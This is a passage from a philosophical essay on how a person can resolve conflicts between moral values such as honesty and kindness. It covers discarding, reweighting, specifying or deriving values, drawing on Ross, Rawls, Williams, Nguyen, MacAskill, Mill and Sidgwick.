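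The principle of minimal change counts against discarding a value. Nora can make her two principles consistent by adding an exception to one of them, which changes her outlook much less than ceasing to care about honesty or kindness would. Knight quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who similarly holds that initially tenable commitments "are not to be given up without reason".

Nora can't use either idea to decide which principle should get the exception unless she has some way to measure entrenchment. John Rawls seemed to leave such choices to the person making them. Richard Brandt described a procedure in which she scores each belief by how strongly she holds it, then makes the revision that keeps the total as high as possible. Fanselow objects to both proposals by imagining a dogmatist who would give up anything else she believes to protect one judgement. If the choice is hers, the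 dogmatist will keep that judgement whatever the evidence. Brandt's procedure would also have her keep it, because she holds it more strongly than all the rest.

Fanselow thinks a person with conflicting beliefs should keep whichever one contributes more to the coherence of the whole set. Coherence depends partly on comprehensiveness, the range of further claims that her beliefs allow her to judge. Someone whose only belief is that a chair is brown is consistent, but has no view about electrons. Coherence also depends on connectedness, the number and strength of the inferential links among her beliefs. A person applies this test only when she finds a conflict. Fanselow doesn't want her to replace all her moral beliefs with the most coherent set she can imagine, which might be bizarre.

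In the table, honesty and kindness are equally comprehensive because each bears on 60 situations, but they could differ in connectedness. If Nora's views about promises, contracts and friendship all draw on honesty and few of her views draw on kindness, she should add the exception to her principle about kindness.

This is more definite than leaving the choice to her, though Fanselow gives no formula for combining the two measures and accepts that they can conflict. A deeper worry is that a central belief can be wrong. A man may have chosen his friends, his politics and his wife based on the belief that his family is better than its neighbours, and he would lose a lot of coherence by giving it up. Fanselow can reply that the belief clashes with other things the man knows, but whether it does depends on how much he knows.

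Fanselow also counts it as a defect when a person can't always follow two logically consistent principles together, such as always being kind and always being just. But he allows that she may have to tolerate the defect if her other beliefs support it strongly enough. One such belief might be that guilt can be appropriate whatever she does.

### What an outweighed value leaves behind

In his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", Williams applied his contrast between beliefs and moral convictions to what remains after a conflict. If Nora thought her train left at six and then reads in the timetable that it leaves at seven, nothing of the old belief remains. If she lies to Paul by praising his novel, she may be sure she chose correctly and still feel uneasy about the lie a week later, and she may look for a gentle way to mention the weak chapters. The moral remainder is whatever she still regrets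 or owes.

Williams thought many ethical theories couldn't account for the remainder, because they treat the losing claim as if it had never bound anyone. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Even if Agamemnon was certain he had acted for the best, he would have reason to regret it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams held that rationality requires us to see every conflict of belief as one we could eventually eliminate, but doesn't require this for ethical conflicts. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* links this view to his distrust of ethical theory, which aims for a tidiness he thought out of place in human motivation.

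Fanselow sets out an argument from guilt, which he attributes to both Williams and Marcus:

1. In some cases, guilt is appropriate whatever the agent does.
2. Guilt is appropriate only if the agent has acted wrongly.
3. So in some cases, the agent acts wrongly whatever she does.

People who deny that moral dilemmas exist can say that regret is appropriate in these cases, and that regret doesn't require wrongdoing. Williams himself later gave the example of a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way that a bystander will not, and we would think less of him if he didn't, but he has broken no obligation. Nora's unease therefore doesn't prove that she was still obliged to tell Paul the truth.

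The remainder can also include something the agent should do. The woman who missed lunch to save someone from drowning should explain herself to her friend and suggest another day. Defenders of dilemmas may see this as what is left of her duty to keep the promise. Opponents can reply that it could just as well be a new duty, which anyone acquires by breaking a promise for a good reason, so the first duty need not have survived.

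The reply seems to succeed against the claim that an obligation survives, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to discard a value. The driver is distressed because he cares about the child's life, and a driver who had stopped caring about children would have nothing to regret. Similarly, Nora can regret lying to Paul only if she still counts honesty as a reason, so if she regrets it, she has kept both values, whether or not an obligation survives.

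Nora's regret is useful because it gives her a motive to avoid the next conflict. Marcus held that people should arrange their lives so that their obligations don't clash. Nora could, for example, tell her friends that she never reads unpublished manuscripts. If she had discarded honesty, she would have no reason to do so, and would go on telling lies that a little planning could have made unnecessary.

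### A value that never changes the outcome

Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on *Value systematization*, describes a case in which an agent appears to lose nothing by discarding a value. The agent scores each option on three values and takes the one with the highest total. Whatever is good by the second value is bad by the other two, and the second is never strong enough to change the result. Ruthenis argues that it makes sense to delete the second value, since including it in every calculation is wasted effort. Ruthenis's example is a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He would always lose more by killing than the thrill is worth, so he conditions himself to lose the urge.

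If the second value never affects a choice, deleting it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, but it is hard to know that it never will. Leo owns a café and cares about his income, his standing in the town and, a little, about the old lime tree outside his door. The table gives his scores for three plans.

| | Income | Standing | Tree | Total | Total without the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
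| Fell the tree and build a terrace | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Keep the tree and build nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Build the terrace around the tree | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

At first only the top two plans are available, and felling the tree comes out ahead whether or not Leo counts the tree's value. He has faced many similar choices, and counting the tree has never changed his decision, so he stops caring about it. Then a builder offers him the third plan at the same price. If he still cared about the tree, he would prefer this plan by 11 to 9. Because he no longer does, the two terraces tie at 9, and he may fell the tree for no gain. By his earlier standards, the third plan dominates felling the tree.

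Ruthenis also considers a value that is occasionally strong enough to matter, and suggests replacing it with a version that counts only then. That doesn't help Leo, because if he ignores the tree whenever it is worth less than 5 points, he ignores it here, where its 2 points would have decided his choice. He could save nearly as much effort by leaving the tree out of routine decisions and considering it only when the other scores are within 2 points of each other.

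The psychopath's case has the same structure. If he ever became powerful enough to kill without losing anything, the urge to kill would decide what he did. Other people should be glad that he got rid of it, because that could change what he does.

An agent may also drop a value because it doesn't fit neatly with the others. *Value systematization* describes an agent that has brought all its values but one under a single broader value. The remaining value now looks disproportionately complex, and discarding it would make the agent's values much simpler. But that value is no less credible than it was when it was one of many.

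### Clear values that leave things out

People can also lose values without deciding to. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with an old friend. They refused to go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He calls this value capture. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. She finds a simplified version in her surroundings, often a number, adopts it unchanged and lets it dominate her decisions.

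His main example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News & World Report*. Before it existed, some schools concentrated on legal research, some on corporate practice and some on serving poor communities, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that, once the ranking existed, most applicants came to care about the ranking itself. Its formula gives the most weight to the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. Many schools abandoned missions that the formula did not measure, because dropping a few places meant fewer donations and applicants.

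Nguyen says that captured values become "clear, coherent, and shared". An applicant might be unable to decide between a school with a good immigration clinic and one near her parents. If she comes to care only about rank, she will choose easily, everyone will understand her choice, and her preferences will contain no cycles or gaps. But this will be because she no longer gives any weight to the clinic or to being near her parents. Greater coherence is therefore poor evidence that someone's values have improved.

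Nguyen doesn't object to all simple measures, and he accepts that the benefits of capture sometimes outweigh the losses. Someone who wants to be healthy can aim for a number of steps each day, ask after a few months whether her body feels any better, and drop the target if it doesn't. That isn't capture, because she still judges the target by her fuller idea of health. She can do this only if she still has that idea. An academic may go on saying that he cares about truth and understanding while judging every paper he writes by its citations. Since he describes his values in the same words as before, he may never notice that anything has changed.

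### Getting a value back

Rosa can correct her decision to eat mussels if the biologist turns out to be wrong. She still cares about suffering, so a study showing that mussels feel pain would make her stop eating them. If she had instead stopped caring about suffering, she could believe the same study and keep eating mussels.

The difference can outweigh everything else in the decision. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that mussels suffer, and that Rosa will have 30 more years in which to eat them. The pleasure is worth 1 a year to her. If they do suffer, the harm she causes is worth 20 a year by her present values. If she still cares about suffering and would learn the truth after one year, the expected value of eating mussels is

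0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (1 − 20) = 25.1.

If she has stopped caring, she carries on for all 30 years whatever she learns, and the expected value is

30 − 0.1 × 20 × 30 = −30.

Both calculations use the same odds and yearly stakes, and differ only in whether learning of the mistake would change what she does.

Fanselow discusses a similar problem for beliefs, which he credits to Patricia Greenspan. Someone has two conflicting beliefs and irrationally drops the one she ought to keep. The other then looks justified, but only because she no longer holds the belief that contradicted it. Fanselow's solution is to test the remaining belief against any earlier belief that she never had good reason to reject, as well as against her current ones. The same precaution makes sense for values. If Nora discards kindness and then checks whether her values conflict, she will find no conflict. To see what she has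 lost, she has to compare her present verdicts with the ones she used to give, including the forty about which she no longer has a view.

She can make that comparison more easily before she discards anything. She could act for a month as if only honesty mattered, then judge the results while she still cares about kindness. She could also ask her friends to tell her if she gets worse, although she would still need a reason to listen to them.

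Sometimes a person wants the change to be permanent. A man who has rid himself of a taste for cruelty doesn't want an easy way to recover it. But he concluded that the taste was bad before he gave it up, and Nora hasn't concluded that kindness is bad.

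## Reducing a value's weight, rank or scope

Nora can avoid most of these losses by keeping both honesty and kindness and reducing the weight, rank or scope of one of them.

### Weighing by judgement

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) offered a provisional list of duties. Some, such as keeping promises and repairing wrongs, rest on a person's own past acts. Gratitude rests on what others have done for her. The remaining duties are justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. Honesty comes under promises, because Ross thought anyone who enters a conversation implicitly undertakes not to lie. Kindness to Paul comes under beneficence or, if the truth would wound him, under not injuring others, which Ross considered more binding than beneficence.

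Ross compared these prima facie, or pro tanto, duties to physical forces. Gravity pulls a body towards each of its neighbours, but the body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. In the same way, a comforting lie tends to be wrong because it is untrue and right because it relieves distress, and whether it is right overall depends on everything about it.

Ross thought nobody could calculate the combined effect of several duties the way a physicist calculates the combined effect of several forces. He held that we know for certain that keeping a promise is prima facie right, but have only a more or less probable opinion about whether any particular act is right overall. He compared judging an act to judging a poem, because no rule takes us from its separate merits and faults to a verdict on the whole. He found no general rules for comparing duties, except that keeping promises,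 making reparation and returning services usually carry a great deal of weight. Where this didn't settle the matter, he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

Nora can settle Paul's question this way without changing her values. If she concludes that she has been overrating honesty in general, she might try to put a number on how much less it should count.

### Four lies and one weight

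Suppose she gives honesty a weight of 1 and kindness a weight of w. A lie is right if its gain in kindness, multiplied by w, exceeds its loss in honesty. To find w, she scores three lies and consults her judgement about each.

| Lie | Cost in honesty | Gain in kindness | Nora's verdict | So w must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a nervous bridegroom that he looks calm | 1 | 3 | Right | above 1/3 |
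| Praising Paul's novel | 4 | 5 | Wrong | below 0.8 |
| Inventing an errand to get a friend to her surprise party | 2 | 2 | Right | above 1 |

No number is both below 0.8 and above 1, so no weight fits.

Nora could give up one of her verdicts. If she decides that the party lie is wrong after all, any weight between 1/3 and 0.8 will do. If she gives up her verdict on the novel instead, any weight above 1 will do. She can't use the arithmetic to decide which verdict to give up.

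She could also question the scale. The calculation assumes that a lie with a score of 4 is twice as bad as one with a score of 2. If badness grows with the square of the score, the three figures become 1, 16 and 4. Her verdicts then require w to be above 1/3, below 3.2 and above 2, so a weight of 2.5 fits all of them. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, draws such changing rates as curves on a graph. He imagines someone who cares about the total satisfaction in a society and about how equally people share it. The less equal the society is, the more extra satisfaction she requires to accept a further loss of equality. Her rate changes, but anyone who knows the curve can predict her judgements, and she is coherent as long as she applies the same curve everywhere.

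A fourth verdict would rule out every such curve. Nora's colleague Dev lost his place during a talk and asks whether anyone noticed. Saying no would have the same scores as the party lie, a loss of 2 and a gain of 2, but she thinks it would be wrong because he is giving the talk again next week. A rule based only on the two scores can't allow one of these lies and forbid the other.

Nora could add an exception for surprise parties, look for a deeper value that explains why the party is different, or let the weight of honesty vary with the circumstances. The friend will learn the truth within hours and be glad of the lie, so Nora might count honesty at half its usual weight in such cases. With w at 0.6, the party lie gains 1.2 and loses 1, while the lie to Dev gains 1.2 and loses 2. This weighting also matches her judgments about the bridegroom and the novel.

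### Whether a reason always weighs the same

Some well-known arguments in ethics assume that weights can't vary like this. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with another who arrives with the same plan, finds the boy drowning by accident and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan objected that this follows only if a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes no difference in any. That assumption seems natural if each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, but factors could combine in other ways, such as by multiplying. Kagan suggested that in self-defence, the moral difference between killing an attacker and letting him die may disappear.

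The assumption could mislead Nora if she generalized from poker. Everyone at the table has agreed to be bluffed, so a false remark about her cards doesn't seem wrong. Suppose their agreement multiplies the wrongness of a falsehood by 0. Nora would then find no moral difference between a player who bluffs and one who doesn't, but she would be mistaken to infer that honesty doesn't matter when she talks to Paul.

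Jonathan Dancy went further than Ross, who allowed the strength of a duty to vary with circumstances, but not its direction. Ross thought that keeping a promise is always prima facie right. Dancy, a holist about reasons, holds that a fact that is a reason for an act in one situation may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason against the act. In one of his examples, someone has borrowed a book from a friend, which would normally give her a reason to return it to him. Then she learns that he stole it from a library. Dancy thinks she now has no reason to return it to him at all.

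One reply is that her full reason was that she had borrowed the book from someone entitled to have it back, and that this reason counts in the same direction wherever it is present. In Nora's numbers, this means that context changes the scores rather than the weights. A bluff at poker scores 0 for dishonesty, and honesty keeps its weight of 1 there as everywhere else.

Nora can reach the same verdicts with either method. Neither method constrains her, however, if she may adjust a number whenever she dislikes the result. She has to decide beforehand which circumstances make a falsehood less bad, which requires something close to a rule.

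### Putting one value first

Rawls thought that a theory of justice needed such rules. He classed Ross as an intuitionist, someone who accepts several first principles and gives no explicit method for ranking or weighing them. He conceded that intuitionism is not irrational and may even be true. He still called an intuitionist conception of justice "but half a conception", because people who accept the same principles can weigh them very differently, and if they can't give ethical grounds for their weights, they have nothing further to discuss.

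Ross had answered a similar complaint in 1930. His main opponents held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, but they counted both knowledge and pleasure as good, so when they had to choose between the two, they too had only an opinion about which was greater. This reply doesn't work against people who think pleasure is the only good. Ross told them that an act has so many effects on pleasure that their test is not easy to apply either. He also saw no reason to expect all duties to have the same ground.

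The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Rawls accepted that any conception of justice relies on intuition somewhere, and he wanted only to reduce that reliance, for the practical reason that citizens need a shared way to settle their claims on one another. He said that if their unaided judgements agreed, it wouldn't matter in practice that nobody could state the principle behind them. Nora doesn't need a whole society to agree before she can answer Paul. Ross's method gives her an answer, though she may not be able to explain to Paul, or to herself, why honesty weighed more this time.

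Rawls proposed, in part, to rank principles in what he called a lexical order. A principle counts only once people have fully satisfied those above it, or where those above it don't apply, so nobody has to weigh one against another. He put equal liberty before the principle that governs economic and social inequalities. To justify the order, he asked what principles people would choose in an imagined situation designed to be fair, and argued that their reasons for adopting the principles could also support ranking them.

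Rawls admitted that a lexical order seems to offend our sense of moderation, and said that it works only if the higher principles have limited application and set definite requirements that people can meet. If the first principle required people to produce the greatest possible satisfaction, the later principles would never apply.

If Nora puts honesty first, she must condemn all four of her lies, including the two she thinks are right, and if she puts kindness first, she must approve all four, including the two she thinks are wrong. She does better to put a narrower rule first, which forbids misleading people about facts they need for an important decision. Paul needs to know about the novel before he gives up his job, and Dev needs to know about the talk before he repeats it. The bridegroom and the friend don't need the truth for such a decision, so she can lie to them out of kindness.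 But the rule would also forbid her to mislead a gunman about where Paul is, because the gunman needs that fact for a decision important to him.

### Exceptions and specification

She could add an exception for gunmen. If she had started from a ban on all lying, she could have added another for surprise parties. Each exception resolves the case that prompted it, but a growing list of them doesn't help her much with the next case, because it doesn't include her reasons for making these exceptions and not others.

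Henry Richardson proposed a more disciplined method in "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990). Specifying a norm means making it more definite by adding clauses about, for example, who should act, when, how or towards whom. The new norm may cover only what the old one covered, and each added clause must be relevant to the old norm. Nora could specify "do not lie" as "do not lie to people about facts they need for an important and legitimate decision". This norm allows her to lie to the gunman without mentioning him as an exception, and it gives her the verdicts she wanted on the four lies.

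Richardson thought a person should accept a specification if it makes her norms fit together better as a whole. He preferred this to intuitive weighing, which he thought leaves people without reasons they can state. Nora limits honesty to important decisions because she thinks the truth matters more than comfort there, which means she is probably still weighing the two. But she has now stated her reason, so Dev can dispute it or hold her to it the next time he asks about a talk.

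If Nora narrows a value's scope instead of lowering its weight, the value gives her no reason at all outside the new scope, as if she had discarded it there. If honesty applies only to important decisions, then telling a stranger a pointless lie about the weather is no worse than telling him the truth. She can avoid this by using the specified norm as a strict rule within its scope and keeping honesty as a weak reason everywhere else.

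### Weighing a value by the chance that it matters

Nora may also want to count honesty for less because she doubts that it matters in some cases. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss this kind of doubt in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A person unsure which moral theory is correct gives each one a probability, called her credence in it. Where the theories measure the strength of reasons on a common scale, MacAskill and his co-authors recommend that she treat this uncertainty much as she would uncertainty about the weather, and choose the option with the highest average score, weighted by her credences.

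The same calculation works for one doubtful value. Suppose Nora is 50 per cent confident that a lie counts against her even when the person deceived will be glad of it. If it does, the loss from the party lie is the full 2, and otherwise it is zero. The expected loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same figure she got by halving the weight of honesty. With w at 0.6, the gain is still 1.2, which exceeds the expected loss, so she should tell the lie.

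Thinking there is a 50% chance that the lie counts fully differs from being sure that it counts half as much, and the difference matters if she can resolve her doubt before the party. If she found that the lie takes 2 off her score, she wouldn't tell it and would score 0. If she found that it takes nothing off, she would tell it and score 1.2. Her expected score if she settles the question first is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Without further thought it is only 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so settling the question is worth up to 0.4 to her. If she were sure that such lies take off exactly half as much as others, more thought about the amount would be worth nothing.

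Theories can't always be put on a common scale, because some only rank options and others measure them in units that can't be compared across theories. For these cases, MacAskill and his co-authors borrow methods from voting, treating each theory somewhat like a voter whose influence depends on the theory's credibility. They also discuss the danger that an improbable theory with enormous stakes will dominate every decision. If Nora gave a 1 per cent chance to a theory that assigns any lie a value of −1,000, that theory alone would lower the expected value of each lie by 10, which is more than any of the gains in her table.

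She may be sure that honesty and kindness both matter. In that case, none of this helps with her difficulty over Paul's novel, and she still needs a weight, a ranking or a rule.

### Averaging, choosing and weakening

*Averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a compromise between sets of values can be worse than any of the originals. Its author was responding to people who proposed averaging many people's values to decide what an AI should aim at. In the post's model, an agent holds each value with a strength v between 0 and 1. Each pair of values has a correlation c between −1 and 1, which is positive if the two tend to recommend the same behaviour and negative if they tend to recommend opposite behaviour. The agent's internal conflict is

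−Σ vᵢ · vⱼ · cᵢⱼ,

summed over all pairs, and the author thinks that lower is better.

The post's example has three values. A and B have a correlation of 1, as do B and C, but A and C have a correlation of −1. One person holds B and C at full strength and doesn't care about A. Another holds A and B at full strength and doesn't care about C. Each has a conflict score of −1. Their average holds B at full strength and A and C at half strength, which gives a worse score of −(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25) = −0.75.

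These correlations are impossible as stated, because if A always agrees with B and B always agrees with C, then A must always agree with C. The example works if all three correlations are a third as large, and the average still scores worse. But the measure gives no reason to discard a value either. Someone who holds all three at full strength scores −(1 + 1 − 1) = −1, the same as the two people who each lack one.

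The author also argues more generally that, on this measure, an average has as much conflict as one would expect in a value system built by copying each value from a randomly chosen person. Real people have presumably removed some of the conflicts among their own values, so their value systems should usually have less conflict than the average, except where the values are independent of one another.

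Several readers doubted that low conflict was worth having. One described a shopper who prefers larger loaves and cheaper ones. These preferences conflict because larger loaves usually cost more, but the shopper would gain nothing by learning to like small or expensive bread. The author replied that a shopper can calculate the best trade-off, whereas moral values often take the form of rules with sharp boundaries. He claimed only that more conflict is worse, not that an agent should eliminate it, and admitted that this claim needed more support. Another reader pointed out that an agent that wants nothing but paperclips has very consistent values. A third noted that people often reduce conflict through bias. Someone who opposes abortion may persuade himself that a ban would hardly burden women, and someone who supports abortion may persuade herself that nothing of value is lost. A person who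 recognises what is lost either way has more internal conflict and probably understands the issue better.

The bread example seems to show decisively that conflict between values is not a fault in itself. Nora's rule about important decisions has the sharp boundaries the author had in mind, but she developed it while keeping both values.

Research on conflicting information gives a better reason to prefer a partial change. Computer scientists often have to build a consistent set of claims from sources that contradict each other. Benferhat, Kaci and colleagues (2001), in *Weakening Conflicting Information for Iterated Revision and Knowledge Integration*, proposed weakening conflicting claims instead of removing them, to lose as little information as possible. Their method keeps more information than an older method that removes the claims, and it needs no more computation. Qi, Liu and Bell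 (2012), in *A Revision-Based Approach to Resolving Conflicting Information*, later generalised a version of it.

Nittka's *Adjusting Adjustments* gives an abstract example, which an office can illustrate. Reliable sources report that Carol has not locked up, that the alarm is off if Ben is in the building, and that the alarm is on if Carol has locked up. Less reliable sources report that Ben is in the building and that Carol has locked up. The two less reliable reports can't both be true, because the alarm would have to be both off and on. The older method removes both reports. The newer one replaces them with the weaker claim that at least one is true. Since Carol has not locked up, it follows that Ben is in the building.

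Nora could similarly weaken her two exceptionless principles by requiring herself to follow at least one of honesty and kindness. This resembles Brink's disjunctive reading of a conflict. Under this rule, she may tell Paul the truth or spare him, but she may not tell him that the book is even worse than she thinks, which would be neither honest nor kind. If she had dropped both values because they clashed, neither would give her a reason not to say that.

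Nittka also argues that weakening can lead to accepting too much. If two highly reliable sources contradict each other and a less reliable one agrees with the first, the method accepts the first source's claim. He compares this to a family in which the parents' wishes rank above their child's. If the parents disagree about having ice cream for dessert, it seems reasonable to let the child decide, but the child's vote shouldn't decide whether they take out a large loan to buy lottery tickets.

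A lexical order of values can go wrong in the same way. If honesty and kindness tie over Paul's novel, Nora's wish for a quiet evening would break the tie in favour of praise, and Paul might give up his job as a result. Nittka's solution is to remember the tie and prevent lower-ranking sources from breaking it. If a decision is necessary, he thinks it more sensible to consult a higher-priority source, as when a legal dispute goes to a higher court. For Nora, that would mean finding a value ranked above both honesty and kindness.

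## Deriving both values from a deeper one

Nora could put a third value above honesty and kindness and consult it when they tie, but she would then have three values to reconcile. She would have only one if honesty and kindness both followed from the third.

### Telling a generalisation from a new name

The easiest way to turn two values into one is to give the pair a single name. Nora could say that she cares about "honkindness", which an act has if it is honest or kind. To apply it, she must still ask whether an act is honest and whether it is kind. Praising Paul's novel would be kind and telling him the truth about it would be honest, so both acts have honkindness, and the new value doesn't help her choose between them.

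A real generalisation passes three tests, and honkindness doesn't pass all of them. First, a real generalisation has fewer independent parts than the values it replaces, where a part is anything Nora has to settle separately. When she weighed her four lies, she used honesty, kindness, a weight of 0.6 for kindness and a discount of one half for lies that the deceived person will welcome. She could have changed any of these parts without changing the others. Giving honesty and kindness the single name "honkindness" still leaves them as separate parts.

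Counting parts takes some care, because anyone can invent a single word for a long list. Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who wrote *Value systematization*, suggests judging a value's simplicity by the concepts an agent already uses to understand the world. Nora already has the idea of what someone wants, so a value built on it is simple for her. Honkindness doesn't make her values simpler, because she would use that concept only to state them.

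A generalisation must also preserve the old verdicts that were sound. A value such as "agree with whoever spoke last" has very few parts, but it would lose most of what Nora believes about lying. Finally, a generalisation must settle new cases without adding a new rule. If Nora has an exception for surprise parties and a friend asks her to help hide a marriage proposal, she must decide whether to extend the exception. With a deeper value, she should be able to decide from the facts about the proposal alone.

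### What Paul would want to know

One candidate for the deeper value is respect for what the other person would want to know. Nora tells people what they would want to know, and she may withhold the rest, lying if necessary.

| Case | Would the person want to know? | What the candidate implies | Nora's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridegroom looks nervous | No, since he can't do anything about it | She may lie | She may lie |
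| Paul's novel is bad | Yes, before he gives up his job | She must not lie | She must not lie |
| The errand is a trick to get a friend to her party | No | She may lie | She may lie |
| People noticed Dev lose his place | Yes, since he is giving the talk again | She must not lie | She must not lie |
| A gunman asks where Paul is | Yes | She must not lie | She may lie |
| A colleague's father has died | There is nothing to tell | Nothing | She should keep him company |

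The candidate gets all four of the original lies right, which no fixed weight on Nora's original scores could do. It also settles cases she hasn't thought about. Suppose she learns that her friend Ines's father had gambling debts, which he paid off before he died. Ines hasn't asked, so a ban on lying doesn't apply, and kindness could favor either telling her or staying quiet. Under the candidate, Nora should find out whether Ines would want to know. She may get the answer wrong, but she doesn't have to choose a new weight or add an exception.

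This works only if she can find out what people would want without first deciding what she ought to tell them. She might ask Paul's wife, or remember how Paul took bad news about an earlier book. If she reasons that he "would want" to know because it would be right to tell him, the proposed deeper value is as empty as honkindness.

The proposed deeper value fails in the gunman case. Nora can exclude people who want a fact for a wicked purpose, but then the value has a second part, which she must also explain. It also gives no guidance on the bereaved colleague. Of the 40 situations in which only kindness gave her a reason, it would cover only those that depend on what she says.

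Nora could broaden the value to respect for whatever people would want, which would then cover the lunch with her colleague. But Paul wants to hear tonight that his book is good, and he also wants not to waste the next five years. The broader value supports both praising the book and telling him the truth, so Nora still has to decide which of his wants to respect. The narrower value does generalise honesty and tact, but it doesn't cover most of kindness.

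### Why something has to give

The want-to-know value joined Nora's principles but also changed them. She can no longer hold that lying is always wrong, or that it is never wrong to say what will spare a friend pain. No better choice of deeper value would have kept both principles unchanged. Let H be the principle about lying, K the principle about pain, and F the facts about Paul's question, namely that praise would be a lie and would spare him pain.

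1. H and F together imply that praising the novel is wrong.
2. K and F together imply that praising the novel is not wrong.
3. Suppose that some deeper principle D entails both H and K.
4. Then D and F together imply that praising the novel is wrong and that it is not wrong.
5. So D is inconsistent with F, and since F is true, D is false.

The same argument works for any two principles that contradict each other in a case that arises. Whatever the deeper principle is, at least one of the two holds only in a restricted form. Here, lying is wrong when the person would want to know the truth, and sparing him pain justifies a lie when he would not, so both principles are restricted.

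The proof doesn't apply to pro tanto reasons, since a deeper principle could fully entail both that a lie's falsity counts against it and that the relief it brings counts in its favour. The want-to-know value excludes more than necessary, since it implies that the falsity of her remark to the bridegroom doesn't count against it at all.

### Mill's umpire

Mill thought that conflicts between moral rules show the need for a principle beneath them. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he called rules such as those against lying and stealing secondary principles, which people can ordinarily follow without working out how each act affects general happiness. But the rules sometimes conflict, and if each has independent authority, there is no "common umpire" to decide between them. Mill thought people would then decide by sophistry and their own wishes. A utilitarian can instead appeal to the first principle,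 utility. Mill accepted that utility may be difficult to apply, but thought it better than having no standard.

The argument supports having some way to settle clashes, but it doesn't show that this has to be a single first principle. Mill accepted this at the start of the same book, where he wrote that morality needs either one fundamental principle or a definite order of precedence among several. Nora would have such an order if she always followed honesty when it clashed with kindness.

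A principle that settles conflicts between values also needn't be the source of those values. In Nora's 100 situations, honesty and kindness clashed in five. If she consults utility in those five and follows honesty and kindness for their own sake in the other 95, she settles every clash but ends up with three independent values instead of two. Mill avoided this result because he believed that the secondary principles already got their authority from utility. He needed a separate argument for that belief, because the need to settle conflicts between the principles doesn't show that they derive from utility.

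### Sidgwick's way from common sense to utility

Sidgwick gave the most careful version of that separate argument in *Methods of Ethics*. He saw that it is difficult to prove a first principle to someone who already has others. Suppose he wants to convince a woman who accepts independent rules of truth and justice that utility is the first principle. If he argues from her rules, his conclusion will override his premises wherever the rules and utility conflict. If he ignores her rules, he gives her no reason she accepts. He therefore argued that the rules are valid "to a certain extent" but "not absolutely valid", and that a more comprehensive principle must complete them.

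Sidgwick first asked whether the rules could stand without support from a deeper principle. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, lists the four conditions Sidgwick set for a self-evident truth. Its terms must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with other self-evident truths, and people must generally agree on it. Agreement matters because if someone equally competent denies what I find obvious, either of us could be the one who is mistaken.

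In a ten-chapter survey, Sidgwick argued that no rule of common-sense morality meets all four conditions. Nearly everyone accepts that we should keep our promises, but it isn't clear whether a promise still binds if circumstances have changed completely and the person who received it has died. Everyone accepts a duty of gratitude too, but it isn't clear whether gratitude should depend on the effort or the benefit. Suppose one neighbour gives up a weekend to mend Nora's fence, which she didn't much mind being broken, and another takes a minute to spot a gas leak that could have killed her. She could reasonably wonder which of them she owes more. Vague rules like these fail the condition of clarity, and each attempt to make one precise loses some of the people who accepted it, so it then fails the condition of agreement.

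These results gave Sidgwick the four points that make up the negative half of his case. Common sense treats truthfulness as a general rule with exceptions, and something further has to organise the exceptions. Justice is too vague to apply without a further principle to define it. Different rules conflict, so something must decide between them. People also formulate the same rule differently, and examining the rule more closely can't settle the difference.

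In the positive half, Sidgwick argued that utility, meaning the effects of actions on happiness, supports the rules we have and their accepted limits, and explains oddities that otherwise look arbitrary. On his account, utility makes vague rules precise in a way that roughly suits common sense, and people naturally turn to it as an "arbiter" when two rules clash. For example, we admire candour in most people but hardly expect it of a diplomat who has secrets to keep, and we expect more courage of a soldier than of a priest. Sidgwick thought these differences reflect how useful the virtue is in each role. He found the same pattern between societies. Where there is little commerce, people condemn lending at interest because the lender usually profits from a neighbour's desperate need.

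Sidgwick called common-sense morality "unconsciously utilitarian", but did not think people had derived their rules from the general happiness. As far as he could tell, the further back one looks, the less aware people were of the connection. He thought morality had been developing towards utilitarianism.

He also did not try to show that utility always agrees with common sense. He observed that complete agreement would almost defeat utility's practical claims, because it would make no difference whether anyone adopted it. To be useful in choosing, a deeper value has to disagree with the old ones somewhere, or at least settle what they left open.

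### How much the derivation proves

Sidgwick's survey shows that common-sense rules are vague at the edges and that people often cite consequences when they try to make them more precise. Hurka argues that it shows no more than this, mainly because Sidgwick had no clear idea of a pro tanto duty. Sidgwick wrote that a collision between two rules is "absolute proof that at least one of the formulae needs qualification". This is true of exceptionless rules, as the argument about H and K shows. But Ross's duties can collide without contradicting each other, so no one has to qualify them when they do. The remaining complaint is that a person with several pro tanto duties can't always say which is stronger.

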